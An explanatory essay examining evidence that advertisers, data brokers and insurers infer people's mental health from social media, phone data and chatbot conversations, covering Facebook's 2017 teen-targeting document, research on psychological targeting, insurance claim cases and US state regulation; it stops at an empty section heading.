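At the start of May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document marked "Confidential: Internal Only". Other outlets relied on the newspaper's account. According to Dixit's BuzzFeed News article, *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document described how algorithms could analyse what young people posted and whom they interacted with to work out when they felt "worthless", "insecure", "defeated", "anxious" or a "failure". It also described how advertisers could reach people as young as 14 at moments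 when they "need a confidence boost".

According to *What's on your mind?* (2017) by the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, the document came from Facebook's Sydney offices and covered 1.9 million high-school users with an average age of 16, 1.5 million students averaging 21 and 3 million young workers averaging 26, all in Australia and New Zealand.

Facebook said that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state", that nobody had ever used the analysis to target advertisements, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. It said the work was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, but conceded that the research had not gone through its usual review. RNZ reported that an advertiser had already received the research.

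These statements are easier to reconcile than they first seem. Dixit quotes a population-level estimate that for young users "Monday - Thursday is about building confidence; the weekend is for broadcasting achievements". A cosmetics brand could use it to buy advertisements on Tuesday evenings for everybody in the age group, with no score attached to anyone, and Facebook's denial would still hold. But Facebook could not have found a weekly pattern without some means of judging individual posts. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook had already done so in 2012, when it changed the mix of emotional posts in 689,003 users' feeds and counted positive and negative words in what those users wrote afterwards.

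The report about "moments" goes further and suggests real-time estimates of individual people's emotional states. If Facebook pitched that to an advertiser, it was offering emotional targeting, even if no one bought it. The reported passages do not show whether the offer was a working product, a plan, or something two salespeople thought would impress a client.

### What Sarah Wynn-Williams alleges

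In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, who had worked on Facebook's policy team, made much stronger claims to the United States Senate. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chaired the Judiciary Committee, summarised them in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Wynn-Williams said that Meta targeted girls aged 13 to 17 when they felt depressed or self-conscious, and that it could tell when a girl took down a selfie or used key words suggesting low mood. Meta then allegedly told advertisers, who could sell her weight-loss supplements or beauty products.

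The fullest version is in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025), which contains her written answers to senators. The senators' questions are dated 16 April 2025, but the answers cite an interview from 1 May. Senator Cory Booker asked how emotional targeting worked and how widespread it was. Wynn-Williams replied that Meta used people's written and deleted posts, photos, comments, private conversations and activity elsewhere on the internet to understand their emotional states, and sold advertisers access to them at useful moments. She wrote that Meta also used financial and health data from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. She called the practice "widespread throughout my years at Meta" and said that the company sold access to fragile teenagers in this way.

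Wynn-Williams was in a position to know some of this. She describes spending countless hours with the company's top executives, who she says worried that the public would learn of emotional targeting but showed no concern for the teenagers. But she worked on policy, not the advertising system, and the answers name no advertiser, campaign or internal product.

She cites two supporting documents, but neither is strong evidence. One is marketing research from 2016 that advised brands in Australia and New Zealand on how to "tap into emotions", which advertisers have always tried to do. The other is a Facebook patent application on inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from users' communications. Companies patent many things they never build. A personality trait is also a lasting disposition, so a model of it would not identify the evening when a girl deletes a selfie.

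The claims also do not fully match the earlier reporting. Booker quoted a passage from Wynn-Williams's book that describes the 2017 document as offering advertisers access to 13- to 17-year-olds across the company's platforms, including Instagram. Dixit's report put the youngest at 14, and the high-school group in RNZ's report averaged 16. The difference has little ethical importance, but it is a reason not to treat the book as a second, independent reading of the document.

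Ordinary ad optimisation could also explain part of what Wynn-Williams describes. If a system learned to show beauty products to girls who had just deleted a photo, the result would look much like the practice she condemns to people inside the company, even if nobody had built a segment called "insecure". Optimisation would not explain some details of her account, particularly the claim that Meta told advertisers about a girl's mood.

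Meta rejected the testimony, which was mostly about its dealings with China, as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". According to Grassley, Meta has consistently pointed to its 2017 statement that it offers no tools for emotional targeting.

### The internal messages

Grassley's letter of 16 April 2025 is important because it quotes messages that people at Facebook wrote to each other, rather than recollections from years later. In one exchange, an employee mentions seeing a list of research topics that included "one about young mothers and their emotional state". The same employee calls the matter "a slippery slope" because "there is some level of [behavioral] targeting". If the employee's account is accurate, the Sydney work was not the only research into users' feelings.

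The other exchange took place while staff were deciding how to answer *The Australian*. Joel Kaplan, then the vice-president for global public policy, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target "on the basis of insecurity or how someone is feeling". Rob Sherman, then the deputy chief privacy officer, replied: "That's correct, unfortunately."

Grassley writes that in light of these records the public statement "appears misleading". That is fair, because an ordinary reader would take the statement to mean that Facebook did not target people by mood, and two senior people evidently thought the company could not promise that. But the exchange does not show that Facebook did target by mood. Sherman may have known of a practice that made the denial false. He may equally have known that the delivery system learned from users' behaviour and that nobody could rule out its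 targeting by mood as a result. In that case, the narrower wording about the tools on offer was the most the company could honestly say. Grassley asked Meta whether it used emotional state in advertising, and demanded its research on targeting and its contracts with advertisers by 30 April 2025. Those records could show which explanation is correct.

Meta has since removed many of its targeting options. In January 2022 it withdrew detailed targeting options that referred to sensitive subjects, including health causes, and since February 2023 advertisers have been able to select users under 18 only by age and location. These changes prevent advertisers from selecting teenagers by labelled interests, but Meta's system can still learn which users respond to which ads.

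### The multistate trial

A trial of Meta could have revealed more about emotional targeting, but the published summaries of the states' claims do not mention it. Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, and the first four (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. They accused Meta of designing features to get children addicted and of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, as ABC News reported in *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* (2026). They also accused it of misleading the public about the risks.

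The trial ended in its second week. Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and add child-safety measures, according to PBS News (*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), and the judge entered the settlement on 26 August. The published accounts of the case report no evidence on advertising by emotional state, but there was little time to present any in such a short trial.

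The terms of Meta's $17 billion settlement do not deal with targeting by inferred emotional state. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on overnight use, hidden like counts, a ban on cosmetic-procedure filters and an independent auditor. Teenagers can also choose a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a review of the settlement documents by the trade publication PPC Land, identifies one direct limit on advertising data, which bars Meta from targeting advertisements with the data on under-13s that it holds for age checks. The settlement also forbids misleading statements, but only about teen safety features, so that ban would probably not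 cover a statement about ad targeting.

Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more was needed to address the company's "abusive underlying data practices". Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, and one of them might still make internal advertising records public.

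### Does matching an advertisement to a person's psychology work?

The dispute about Facebook is more pressing if emotional targeting affects sales. The best-known evidence that it might is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which describes three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people on Facebook.

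Advertisers could not select users by personality, so the team used interests as a proxy. It used a database of volunteers who had taken a personality test and shared their Facebook Likes to find pages whose fans were, on average, especially extraverted or especially introverted, then aimed advertisements at people with those interests. For a beauty retailer, one advertisement for extraverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and one for introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Each audience saw both kinds. The other two experiments advertised a crossword app, with messages matched to openness to experience, and a simple puzzle game, with a message matched to introversion. Matching the message to the audience brought up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases.

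Those percentages are based on small numbers of purchases. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and produced 390 purchases, roughly one for every 8,000 people. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, the matched advertisements sold to about 15 women in every 100,000 and the others to about 10. Five extra sales per 100,000 people can pay for a campaign, but the effect is far too small to amount to control over anybody's behaviour.

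Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that the experiments were not properly randomised (*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, 2018). The experimenters chose an audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's system chose which members saw it. Suppose that within the extraverted audience the system showed the dancing advertisement to keen online shoppers and the quiet one to people who rarely buy. The dancing advertisement would sell more even if its wording made no difference. Matz and colleagues answered that Facebook's optimisation was very unlikely to explain the results, since it would have had to favour matched pairs of advertisement and audience in particular. That is reasonable, but the experiments still lacked proper randomisation. Braun and Schwartz later strengthened the general objection by showing that platforms' own tools for comparing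 two advertisements can send them to different kinds of people (*Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*, 2025).

Even if this objection is right, and the extra sales came from Facebook's automatic selection of viewers rather than from the psychological message, the advertiser would benefit just as much and vulnerable people would be no better protected.

Later randomized experiments have given mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report that participants found messages ChatGPT wrote to fit their psychological profiles more persuasive than messages that did not fit. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor political messages using recipients' personal details. The tailored messages changed opinions, but no more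 than the best untailored ones. Both studies measured survey responses, not purchases.

None of these experiments selected people by low mood. Extraversion and openness are lasting traits that carry no stigma, and a result about them is little evidence of whether a sad person is easier to sell to. A direct test would mean trying to exploit distressed people, which an ethics board would be unlikely to approve. Advertisers could learn the answer from their own sales figures, but would have no reason to publish them.

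### An imitation of an advertising company

Academic researchers can at least estimate what a company could learn. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built Priva-See, a system that copies their best judgment of how an advertising company would use language models to profile people. It uses phone data, not social media posts. An app asks for access to photos, contacts, calendar, location and, on iPhones, reminders, all of which social media apps commonly request.

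The app uploads up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the current location and ten photos. It picks photos that are likely to be sensitive, favouring screenshots and folders with names like "private" or "secret". Two freely downloadable Llama models from Meta, one for text and one for images, then draw conclusions about subjects such as health, politics and relationships. A further step selects the conclusions most likely to be sensitive, specific and correct, and the participant sees five. The process takes under three minutes on average.

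The team recruited 465 adults in the United States through an online research platform, paid each $15, and asked them to rate the accuracy of the system's conclusions. Participants rated 48.8 per cent of the conclusions as accurate, 16.7 per cent as somewhat accurate, and 30.9 per cent as inaccurate to some degree.

Only 2.6 per cent of the conclusions, about 60 in all, concerned mental health, and another 8.5 per cent concerned medical conditions. One participant confirmed a conclusion that identified a history of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and named the medicine. Another conclusion linked the user, or someone close to the user, to trauma and a search for information about complex post-traumatic stress disorder. The study gives no separate accuracy figure for mental health, and nobody checked the ratings against medical records.

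These successes differ from a depression score because a medicine's name in a calendar or a photo of a prescription almost directly reveals the condition, so the model mainly has to find it. A depression score usually has to rest on indirect evidence, which misled the models that read teenagers' Instagram messages. Priva-See could also choose which five things to tell each person, so it could leave out mental health when a phone held no clue about it. An advertiser who wants a list of depressed people needs an answer for everybody. And 23.9 per cent of Priva-See's conclusions were about "you or someone close to you", which makes them more likely to be true.

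Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier finding that data brokers were right 24.4 per cent of the time about people's gender and age group. The comparison favours Priva-See because the brokers had to answer a fixed question about every person. The team also argues that its accuracy figures are a lower bound for industry, because it had eight graphics processors and a few minutes per person, while a large platform has tens of thousands of processors and can keep collecting data. That seems right for finding facts in a person's files, especially since the team's models are well behind the current best. More computing power would help less with inferring a state of mind that has left no trace on the phone.

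Some of the errors would still be useful to an advertiser. In one, the system inferred from photos that the user rode horses, but the rider was the user's daughter. The researchers call such conclusions "accurate-adjacent", since the parent may well pay for the riding lessons. If the inference were about mental health, the same mistake would add a daughter's illness to her father's profile.

Priva-See shows that such a system can be built, but not that any advertising company has built one. Copying it would not be expensive, though. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes language-model agents that compile profiles of strangers from public data alone, without an app on the person's phone. *Understanding Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations in Online Advertising* (2024) reports that people on both sides of the Atlantic object to being profiled to roughly the same degree, even when the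 technology keeps their data on their own device.

### Lists for sale and therapy data

An advertiser who wants to reach people with depression may be able to buy data about them instead of using a model to infer who they are. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, a Duke University report, Joanne Kim (2023) describes asking to buy mental health data in bulk from 37 data brokers. Eleven were willing and able to sell it. The data covered people with depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and other conditions, and some included details such as ethnicity, age and postcode. One broker asked $275 for 5,000 aggregated records, and others charged tens of thousands of dollars a year for a subscription. Kim often could not establish whether the records identified individuals.

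Sellers of this kind remain in business. Radway and colleagues cite Datamasters, which held names, addresses and contact details for millions of people with specific medical conditions. They also cite Gravy Analytics, which collected and sold location data from about a billion devices, including visits to medical offices, in some cases without consent. Regular visits to a psychiatric clinic reveal more about someone's mental health than most posts would. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, took action against Gravy Analytics in 2024, and hackers stole terabytes of its location data in 2025.

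None of this shows that brokers score people's social media posts. Their health lists can come from surveys, purchases, apps and websites, and a buyer usually couldn't tell which. A broker could add a depression score to a list, and the buyer might not know that a model had produced it.

The clearest documented use of mental health information for advertising is by BetterHelp, an online counselling company, and it involved no data broker or model of mood. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission announced that BetterHelp would pay $7.8 million over its sharing of customers' data with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies. According to the Commission, BetterHelp gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy and had it find similar people to show advertisements to, which brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. The therapy history was disclosed data, but Facebook's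 system inferred who resembled those customers from whatever they had in common, without anyone having to define the similarity.

### Chatbot conversations

Conversations with chatbots are a richer source of information than posts because people tell chatbots things they would not publish. In October 2025, Meta announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the content and advertisements they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. The company said it would not use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, politics and a few other sensitive topics to show people advertisements. The initial launch excluded the European Union and the United Kingdom, where data protection law is stricter about such information.

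OpenAI published its advertising rules in January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, and began testing advertisements with adult users in the United States the following month. It promised not to sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers. It also promised to keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects, including health, mental health and politics, and to show none to users it predicted were under 18. OpenAI does use the topic of a conversation to choose advertisements, and users can switch off personalisation.

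Both sets of rules work by topic, which leaves a gap. They exclude a conversation in which someone asks about antidepressants, because it is plainly about health. But the user with the bike lights might only ask for a film to watch at four in the morning, or for a polite way to cancel on friends again. Whether that counts as a conversation about mental health depends on the company's classifier, which has to detect possible depression before the company can keep its promise to ignore it. If the classifier misses it, the system treats the conversation as an ordinary one and can learn from it which advertisements sleepless people click.

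## Do insurers use social media to judge an applicant's or claimant's mental health?

Some insurers read the social media posts of people who claim benefits, and at least one claimant with depression says she lost her payments because of cheerful photographs on Facebook. There is much less evidence that insurers use posts in underwriting, the decision whether to cover an applicant and at what price. New York's regulator questioned 160 life insurers, and reportedly only one used social media, shopping or internet data for that purpose. The best-documented cases involve staff looking at posts rather than a model computing a depression score. Most of the evidence also predates the language models that made such scores easy to produce, so it is weak evidence of what insurers do now.

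### Applying for cover and claiming on it

In traditional life insurance underwriting, the applicant answers health questions, the insurer may order medical records or a blood test, and an underwriter assigns a risk class that sets the price. Many insurers now also offer accelerated underwriting, in which a model uses databases to approve some applicants within minutes, without a medical examination. Insurers could include a depression score inferred from social media posts among the model's inputs. They could also use the score to decide which applicants qualify for accelerated underwriting and which need an examination.

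Claims are the other point where a score could matter. Someone whose depression stops them working sends the insurer a doctor's report and, if the insurer accepts it, receives a monthly payment. The insurer periodically checks whether the person is still unable to work. A score could prompt an investigation, or the insurer could treat it as evidence that the illness has passed.

An insurer looks for signs of illness in an applicant and signs of health in a claimant. The invented user who posted about being awake until four might pay more for a policy because of that post and later lose a claim because of a photograph from a party. A model's false positives therefore cost applicants money, while its false negatives harm claimants who really are depressed.

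The type of insurance determines how much mental illness may legally affect the price. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 stops insurers from refusing individual customers or charging them more because of their medical history, except in some products such as short-term plans, so pricing ordinary health cover by a depression score would be unlawful however accurate the score. Life insurers may usually consider a history of depression. In New York they may do so only where the law permits it and the difference in treatment is based on sound actuarial principles or on actual or reasonably expected experience. Disability insurers have the strongest financial interest in an applicant's or claimant's mental health, because depression itself can stop people working, and many of their policies pay for mental illness for only two years.

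### What insurers have used in underwriting

Insurers began testing consumer data well before language models could analyze posts. *Will Insurers Begin to Use Social Media Postings to Calculate Premiums* (2012), from the legal column Justia Verdict, describes a trial by the consultancy Deloitte and the US arm of the insurer Aviva on 60,000 recent applicants. A model that relied partly on marketing data was "persuasive" in reproducing the results of ordinary underwriting. Deloitte illustrated the method with imaginary customers. One, "Beth", had no adverse medical history and an acceptable weight, but she bought fast food and weight-loss equipment, watched a lot of television and showed signs of bankruptcy, so she seemed to fit a group with higher expected mortality.

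Around the same time, Celent, another consultancy, suggested that insurers could use social media to help price policies. Its analyst Mike Fitzgerald later commented under the column that insurers did not use social data to set prices, which US states regulate heavily, but already used it in decisions on eligibility and risk. He did not name any insurers.

The clearest attempt to price insurance from people's posts was a British car insurance scheme that Admiral announced in 2016. The insurer planned to look in Facebook users' posts for personality traits linked to safe driving and set their premiums accordingly. Admiral dropped the scheme a couple of hours before launch because Facebook found that it would breach the platform's privacy rules, according to Which?'s *Could your Facebook posts affect your car insurance quotes* (2018). Facebook can change those rules, and adapting the scheme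 to look for low mood would have needed little new engineering.

New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, asked life insurers about their use of outside data in June 2017, and its investigation lasted 18 months. It found insurers using home ownership, credit records, education and court judgments. *New York Insurers Can Evaluate Your Social Media Use* (Scism, 2019) reports that only one of the 160 insurers used social media, retail purchases or internet activity in underwriting. That figure came from an unnamed person familiar with the findings, and nobody has said which of the three kinds of data the insurer used or whether it tried to infer health from them. The insurers also had reason to describe their practices cautiously, because the regulator could penalise them.

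A McKinsey partner also told Scism that companies were collecting social media data but had not shown it to be accurate enough for underwriting. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, whose model more than 30 insurers were using, said the model drew on public records and not on social media. Samantha Chow, an industry analyst quoted in an article on the website of the Life Insurance Council of New York, said insurers rarely used social media data in underwriting. Vendors were more enthusiastic and offered insurers data on the condition of an applicant's phone and on how the applicant looked in a photograph.

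In 2023, 14 states conducted a broader survey of life insurers through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators coordinate. According to the NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, the states agreed not to use the answers to judge companies' legal compliance, so insurers had less reason to withhold information. *2023 Life Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) summarises the replies of 161 companies, 94 of which were using, planning to use or exploring predictive models. Among pricing and underwriting models, 30 per cent used medical data, 17 per cent demographic data, 15 per cent driving behaviour and 14 per cent credit-based scores. Those were the four most common types, so at most about 14 per cent of the models could have used online media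 data, and the true share may be close to zero. Almost half of the pricing and underwriting models were automated.

Online media data was more common in marketing, where 17 per cent of the models used it, nearly all of it from outside suppliers. Twenty-four companies used models to target online advertisements. An insurer could use marketing to avoid a group that it may not lawfully charge more, by showing its advertisements to people who seem healthy. Nothing in the survey suggests that any insurer does this based on people's mood. An insurer could also do this without a mental health score, by having an advertising platform find people similar to its profitable customers, as BetterHelp did.

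### Photographs as evidence against depression

Nathalie Blanchard, an IBM employee in Quebec diagnosed with major depression, was on long-term sick leave and received monthly payments from the insurer Manulife until they stopped in 2009. Blanchard said Manulife told her she was available for work because of Facebook, and that her agent described photographs of her at a Chippendales show, at her birthday party and on a beach holiday. She also said her doctor had advised her to try to have fun, according to the Associated Press' *Canadian woman loses benefits over Facebook photo* (2009). Canadian HR Reporter's *Insurance agent saw photos of employee at a bar and on vacation* reports that her lawyer asked for a new psychiatric evaluation. Blanchard sued, and the trial was due in January 2012.

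Manulife would not discuss the case but said that it "would not deny or terminate a valid claim solely based on" such websites, which leaves room for photographs to count along with other evidence. In *Depressed girls gone wild*, Cosh objected at the time that the Facebook explanation rested entirely on Blanchard's account of what the company had told her, and that Manulife might have had a dozen other reasons. Cosh also argued that an insurer has to ask whether a claimant is making a genuine effort to return to work, not only whether the claimant is depressed. Both points are fair, but Manulife did not deny using Facebook in its investigations, and photographs of a party are weak evidence on either question. Blanchard's lawyer, Tom Lavin, told the Los Angeles Times that nobody posts pictures of themselves "crying in a dark room" (*Insurers are scouring social media for evidence of fraud*,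 2011).

When Facebook had just over two billion monthly users, Bloomberg Law, a legal news service, reported that six insurers, including MetLife, Aetna and Unum, had recently cited social media posts when denying or ending disability benefits. An executive at Marshall Investigative Group, which sells social media checks, estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of disability insurers monitored social media in some form. Sun Life said it reviewed posts only in the small number of claims where it suspected fraud. A social media investigation cost about a third as much as one day of physical surveillance, and investigators also looked at the profiles of claimants' relatives.

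Most of the examples concern physical ability, where a post can sometimes show whether a claim is true. A video of someone racing motorcycles is good evidence against a claimed back injury. A photo of an evening out doesn't contradict a claim of depression in the same way, since a depressed person can enjoy socialising and treatment may encourage it. Matthew Pulle, a lawyer for claimants, told Bloomberg Law that many people with disabilities have at least mild depression and that they should go out and socialise without being penalised for it.

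Investigators still sell this service. *Social Media Investigations* (2026), a sponsored article by the firm Hodson PI in Claims Journal, describes finding all of a claimant's known profiles, reviewing the public posts and preserving them for court. It warns against drawing conclusions from isolated posts. The article advertises a search for facts that contradict a claim, and it is not evidence that insurers use software to estimate claimants' moods.

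Automating the check with a mental-health inference model would be risky for claimants because most of them are ill. Suppose an insurer applies the tool from the earlier example, with 80 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity, to 2,000 people receiving benefits for depression, of whom 1,900 are depressed. The tool would fail to flag 380 of the depressed claimants and 85 of the other 100. If the insurer treated those 465 people as recovered, it would be wrong about 82 per cent of them. A tool as weak as the Facebook model tested on hospital patients would, at the same specificity, miss about 1,200 of the depressed claimants.

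In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 46 per cent wanted AI to have no part in decisions on health insurance claims, and only 5 per cent were open to AI making them without human review (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). Fewer people would accept AI in any role for this task than for any of the other seven healthcare tasks in the survey. The share open to AI having some role in claims decisions was 65 per cent among Asian adults, 45 per cent among Hispanic adults, 40 per cent among White adults and 39 per cent among Black adults. Patients trusted doctors more than health insurers to use AI in their interests, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Reject Use of AI for Medical and Coverage Decisions* (2026).

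The survey did not ask about social media or disability claims. Most respondents wanted a person to make the final decision, but according to Blanchard, a person did look at her photographs. Human review helps only if the reviewer knows how little a post reveals about depression.

### The rules in New York, Colorado and other states

New York acted first, when its Department of Financial Services sent life insurers a circular letter in January 2019 interpreting existing law. The letter covered external consumer data, meaning information that an insurer gets from outside the application and medical records. According to ThinkAdvisor, an industry news site, the Department warned about models that "purport to make predictions about a consumer's health status" from social media, shopping, location or photographs. It thought that such models might lack an actuarial basis and could disadvantage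 legally protected groups more than others. It also told insurers not to use outside data to obtain information that they could not lawfully collect directly.

The letter did not ban social media data. *An Unconventional Circular Letter* (2019), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two requirements an insurer must meet. Actuarial principles or experience must support the use of the data, and the insurer must have a valid explanation of how and why the data distinguish people's risk of death. A depression score might meet the first requirement if people with high scores died earlier. The insurer would struggle to meet the second if the score, like many of the models in the research, relied on how often people write "I".

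An insurer must also give a rejected applicant the specific reasons and the source of the information, even if a vendor keeps its method secret. The duty also applies when the insurer uses the score only to decide who needs a medical examination, because losing access to the accelerated route counts as an adverse decision. I suspect this disclosure duty deters insurers more than the statistical tests do, since few would want to tell an applicant that they had inferred depression from the applicant's posts.

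In July 2024 the Department issued a second letter, which Locke Lord (2024) describes as clarifying the first. It covers artificial intelligence as well as external data, and applies to insurers authorised to write any insurance in New York (Tam and Potesky, 2024). Insurers must carry out a three-step assessment (Alston & Bird, 2024) and document it. The insurer checks whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on similar customers or on a protected group. If it does, the insurer must find a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then look for a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same business need.

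According to *Insurers in the crosshairs over AI* (Green, 2024), the numerical part of this testing covers only protected groups for which the insurer has data or can reasonably estimate membership. Insurers do not have to collect more data. An insurer can often estimate race from names and addresses, but it has no comparable way to learn which applicants have an undisclosed mental illness. It could therefore test whether a depression score treats Black and White applicants differently, but testing how the score treats people with a mental disability would be much harder.

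A 2021 Colorado statute forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or models built on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Its definition of external consumer data explicitly includes social media habits, and it covers marketing and claims handling as well as underwriting. The state's insurance regulator issued detailed rules for life insurers in 2023. It extended them to car and health insurers on 20 August 2025, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). The extended rules took effect on 15 October 2025, and the newly covered insurers had until 1 July 2026 to comply in full, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society.

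The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to govern their use of external consumer data, manage the risks and report to the regulator. Insurers that use none can attest to that instead. These filings could eventually give a better count of insurers using such data than New York's investigation did, although the regulation's confidentiality section may keep the details from the public. The list of products omits disability insurance, even though depression matters most for that type and insurers are known to read posts when handling it.

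Most other states have relied on guidance. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state's regulator can issue as its own. It states that existing laws, including those against unfair discrimination, apply to decisions that AI makes or supports, and calls for insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI. Nearly a dozen states had adopted it by August 2024, according to Green, and more have followed. The NAIC's life insurance committee adopted guidance on external data in accelerated underwriting in August 2024, according to the NAIC's *Accelerated Underwriting* page. The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses risk or sets prices in life and health insurance as high-risk.

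None of these American rules prohibits depression scores by name. Whether a life insurer could lawfully use one depends on what counts as unfair discrimination in pricing.

### Pricing by the score

The tool in the earlier example screened 10,000 adults and flagged 2,150, of whom 800 were depressed. Suppose a depressed customer costs an insurer £150 a year and any other customer £100. If the insurer charged everyone the same price, it would break even at £105. If it set prices using the tool's flags, it would break even by charging flagged customers £118.60 and the rest £101.27.

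| | People | Yearly cost of each | Single price | Price using the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, depressed | 800 | £150 | £105 | £118.60 |
| Flagged, not depressed | 1,350 | £100 | £105 | £118.60 |
| Not flagged, depressed | 200 | £150 | £105 | £101.27 |
| Not flagged, not depressed | 7,650 | £100 | £105 | £101.27 |

Actuaries usually call a price fair if it matches the expected cost of the group that pays it. Both new prices meet that standard, and the insurer makes no extra profit from the flagged customers. But the 1,350 flagged people who are not depressed pay about 19 per cent more than they cost. The extra money covers part of the cost of the 800 flagged people with depression, who still pay less than they cost.

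The fact that a group price is wrong for many individuals is not enough to condemn it. Young drivers, for example, pay more for car insurance although most of them will not crash. But customers know their age and can correct it if the insurer has it wrong, whereas a person flagged by the score may never learn that it exists. The score also stands in for a fact about the customer's health that the insurer could ask about or check with a doctor.

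The gain in accuracy also depends heavily on the tool. Under the single price, the 9,000 people without depression together pay £45,000 more than they cost, which covers an equal shortfall from the 1,000 depressed people. The score reduces that transfer to about £34,900. With a tool as weak as the Facebook model, at the same specificity, the insurer would break even by charging flagged customers about £110.80 and the rest about £103.80, and the transfer would still be about £43,600. The insurer would remove 3 per cent of the mispricing while charging 1,350 people without depression about 11 per cent more than they cost.

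Insurers defend pricing by risk mainly by pointing to adverse selection, the tendency of people who expect to claim to buy more insurance. If every depressed person bought the policy at £105 but only half of the others did, the average cost per customer would rise to about £109. The insurer would have to raise its price, more of the healthy customers would leave, and the price might have to rise again. Charging people closer to their own expected cost slows this process.

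The adverse selection argument holds only if applicants know something the insurer does not. Life and disability insurers already ask about diagnoses and treatment, and New York's regulator expressly allows life insurers to consult prescription databases. An applicant who lies also risks losing the cover. A score from posts would therefore add the most information about people with undiagnosed depression, many of whom do not know they are depressed and so cannot have bought a policy because of it. Some people feel unwell and put off seeing a doctor until they have cover, and the argument holds for them. An insurer proposing such a score ought to find out first how many people do this.

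Competition creates a stronger pressure on insurers to use the score. Suppose one company keeps the single price of £105 and a rival starts using the score. The rival can attract unflagged customers by offering them about £101. The first company keeps the flagged customers, who cost £118.60 on average, and loses £13.60 on each. It then has to copy the rival or stop selling the policy, whatever it thinks of the method. Insurers would therefore find it hard to keep a voluntary promise not to use such scores, whereas banning all insurers from using them would remove the rival's advantage. A ban would not remove adverse selection, which is why the Affordable Care Act combined its ban on pricing by medical history with subsidies and limited enrolment periods that encourage healthy people to buy cover.

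### Proxy discrimination and silence

Proxy discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral measure predicts cost because it stands in for a legally protected characteristic. In health insurance, a depression score would be a clear case, because it would reintroduce medical history that the insurer may not use. Life insurance is less clear, because an insurer that may lawfully consider depression can describe the score as a less precise measure of a permitted factor. The objection then has to be that the score is too imprecise.

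The score might also stand in for race. Suppose two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who are depressed. In the first group the tool works as before and flags 215 people. In the second it flags 275, because it finds only 50 of the depressed people and wrongly flags a quarter of the others, perhaps because of differences in writing style. More people in the second group pay the higher price, although the two groups cost the insurer the same. Colorado's statute addresses this situation by treating a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group as unfair if it exceeds the reasonable correlation with the insurer's actual losses and costs. The concern is realistic because depression models have performed poorly on Black Americans' Facebook posts.

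Birny Birnbaum, a consumer advocate who has pressed the NAIC on this subject for years, objected to insurers' use of social media and facial analytics. In a letter quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Group Defines 'Accelerated Underwriting' Over Industry Protests*, Birnbaum accepted that accelerated underwriting could bring faster decisions and broader access, but warned of unfair treatment by "black-box algorithms with little or no regulatory oversight". Social media data could help some applicants, since an insurer might approve people with reassuring profiles without a medical examination. People who post little or write openly about feeling low would be left on the slower route.

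Pricing by the score could also discourage people from seeking help. If people knew that their posts in a support forum could raise their premiums, some would stop writing them, and some might avoid a diagnosis. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from claims rather than pricing. One California lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that he required all his clients to shut down their social media profiles or tighten the privacy settings. Rebecca Grey, a lawyer for disability claimants, told Bloomberg Law that for many housebound people social media is the only way to socialise, and that losing it can make their disability worse.

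## Do platforms, schools, employers and governments use such inferences to watch people?

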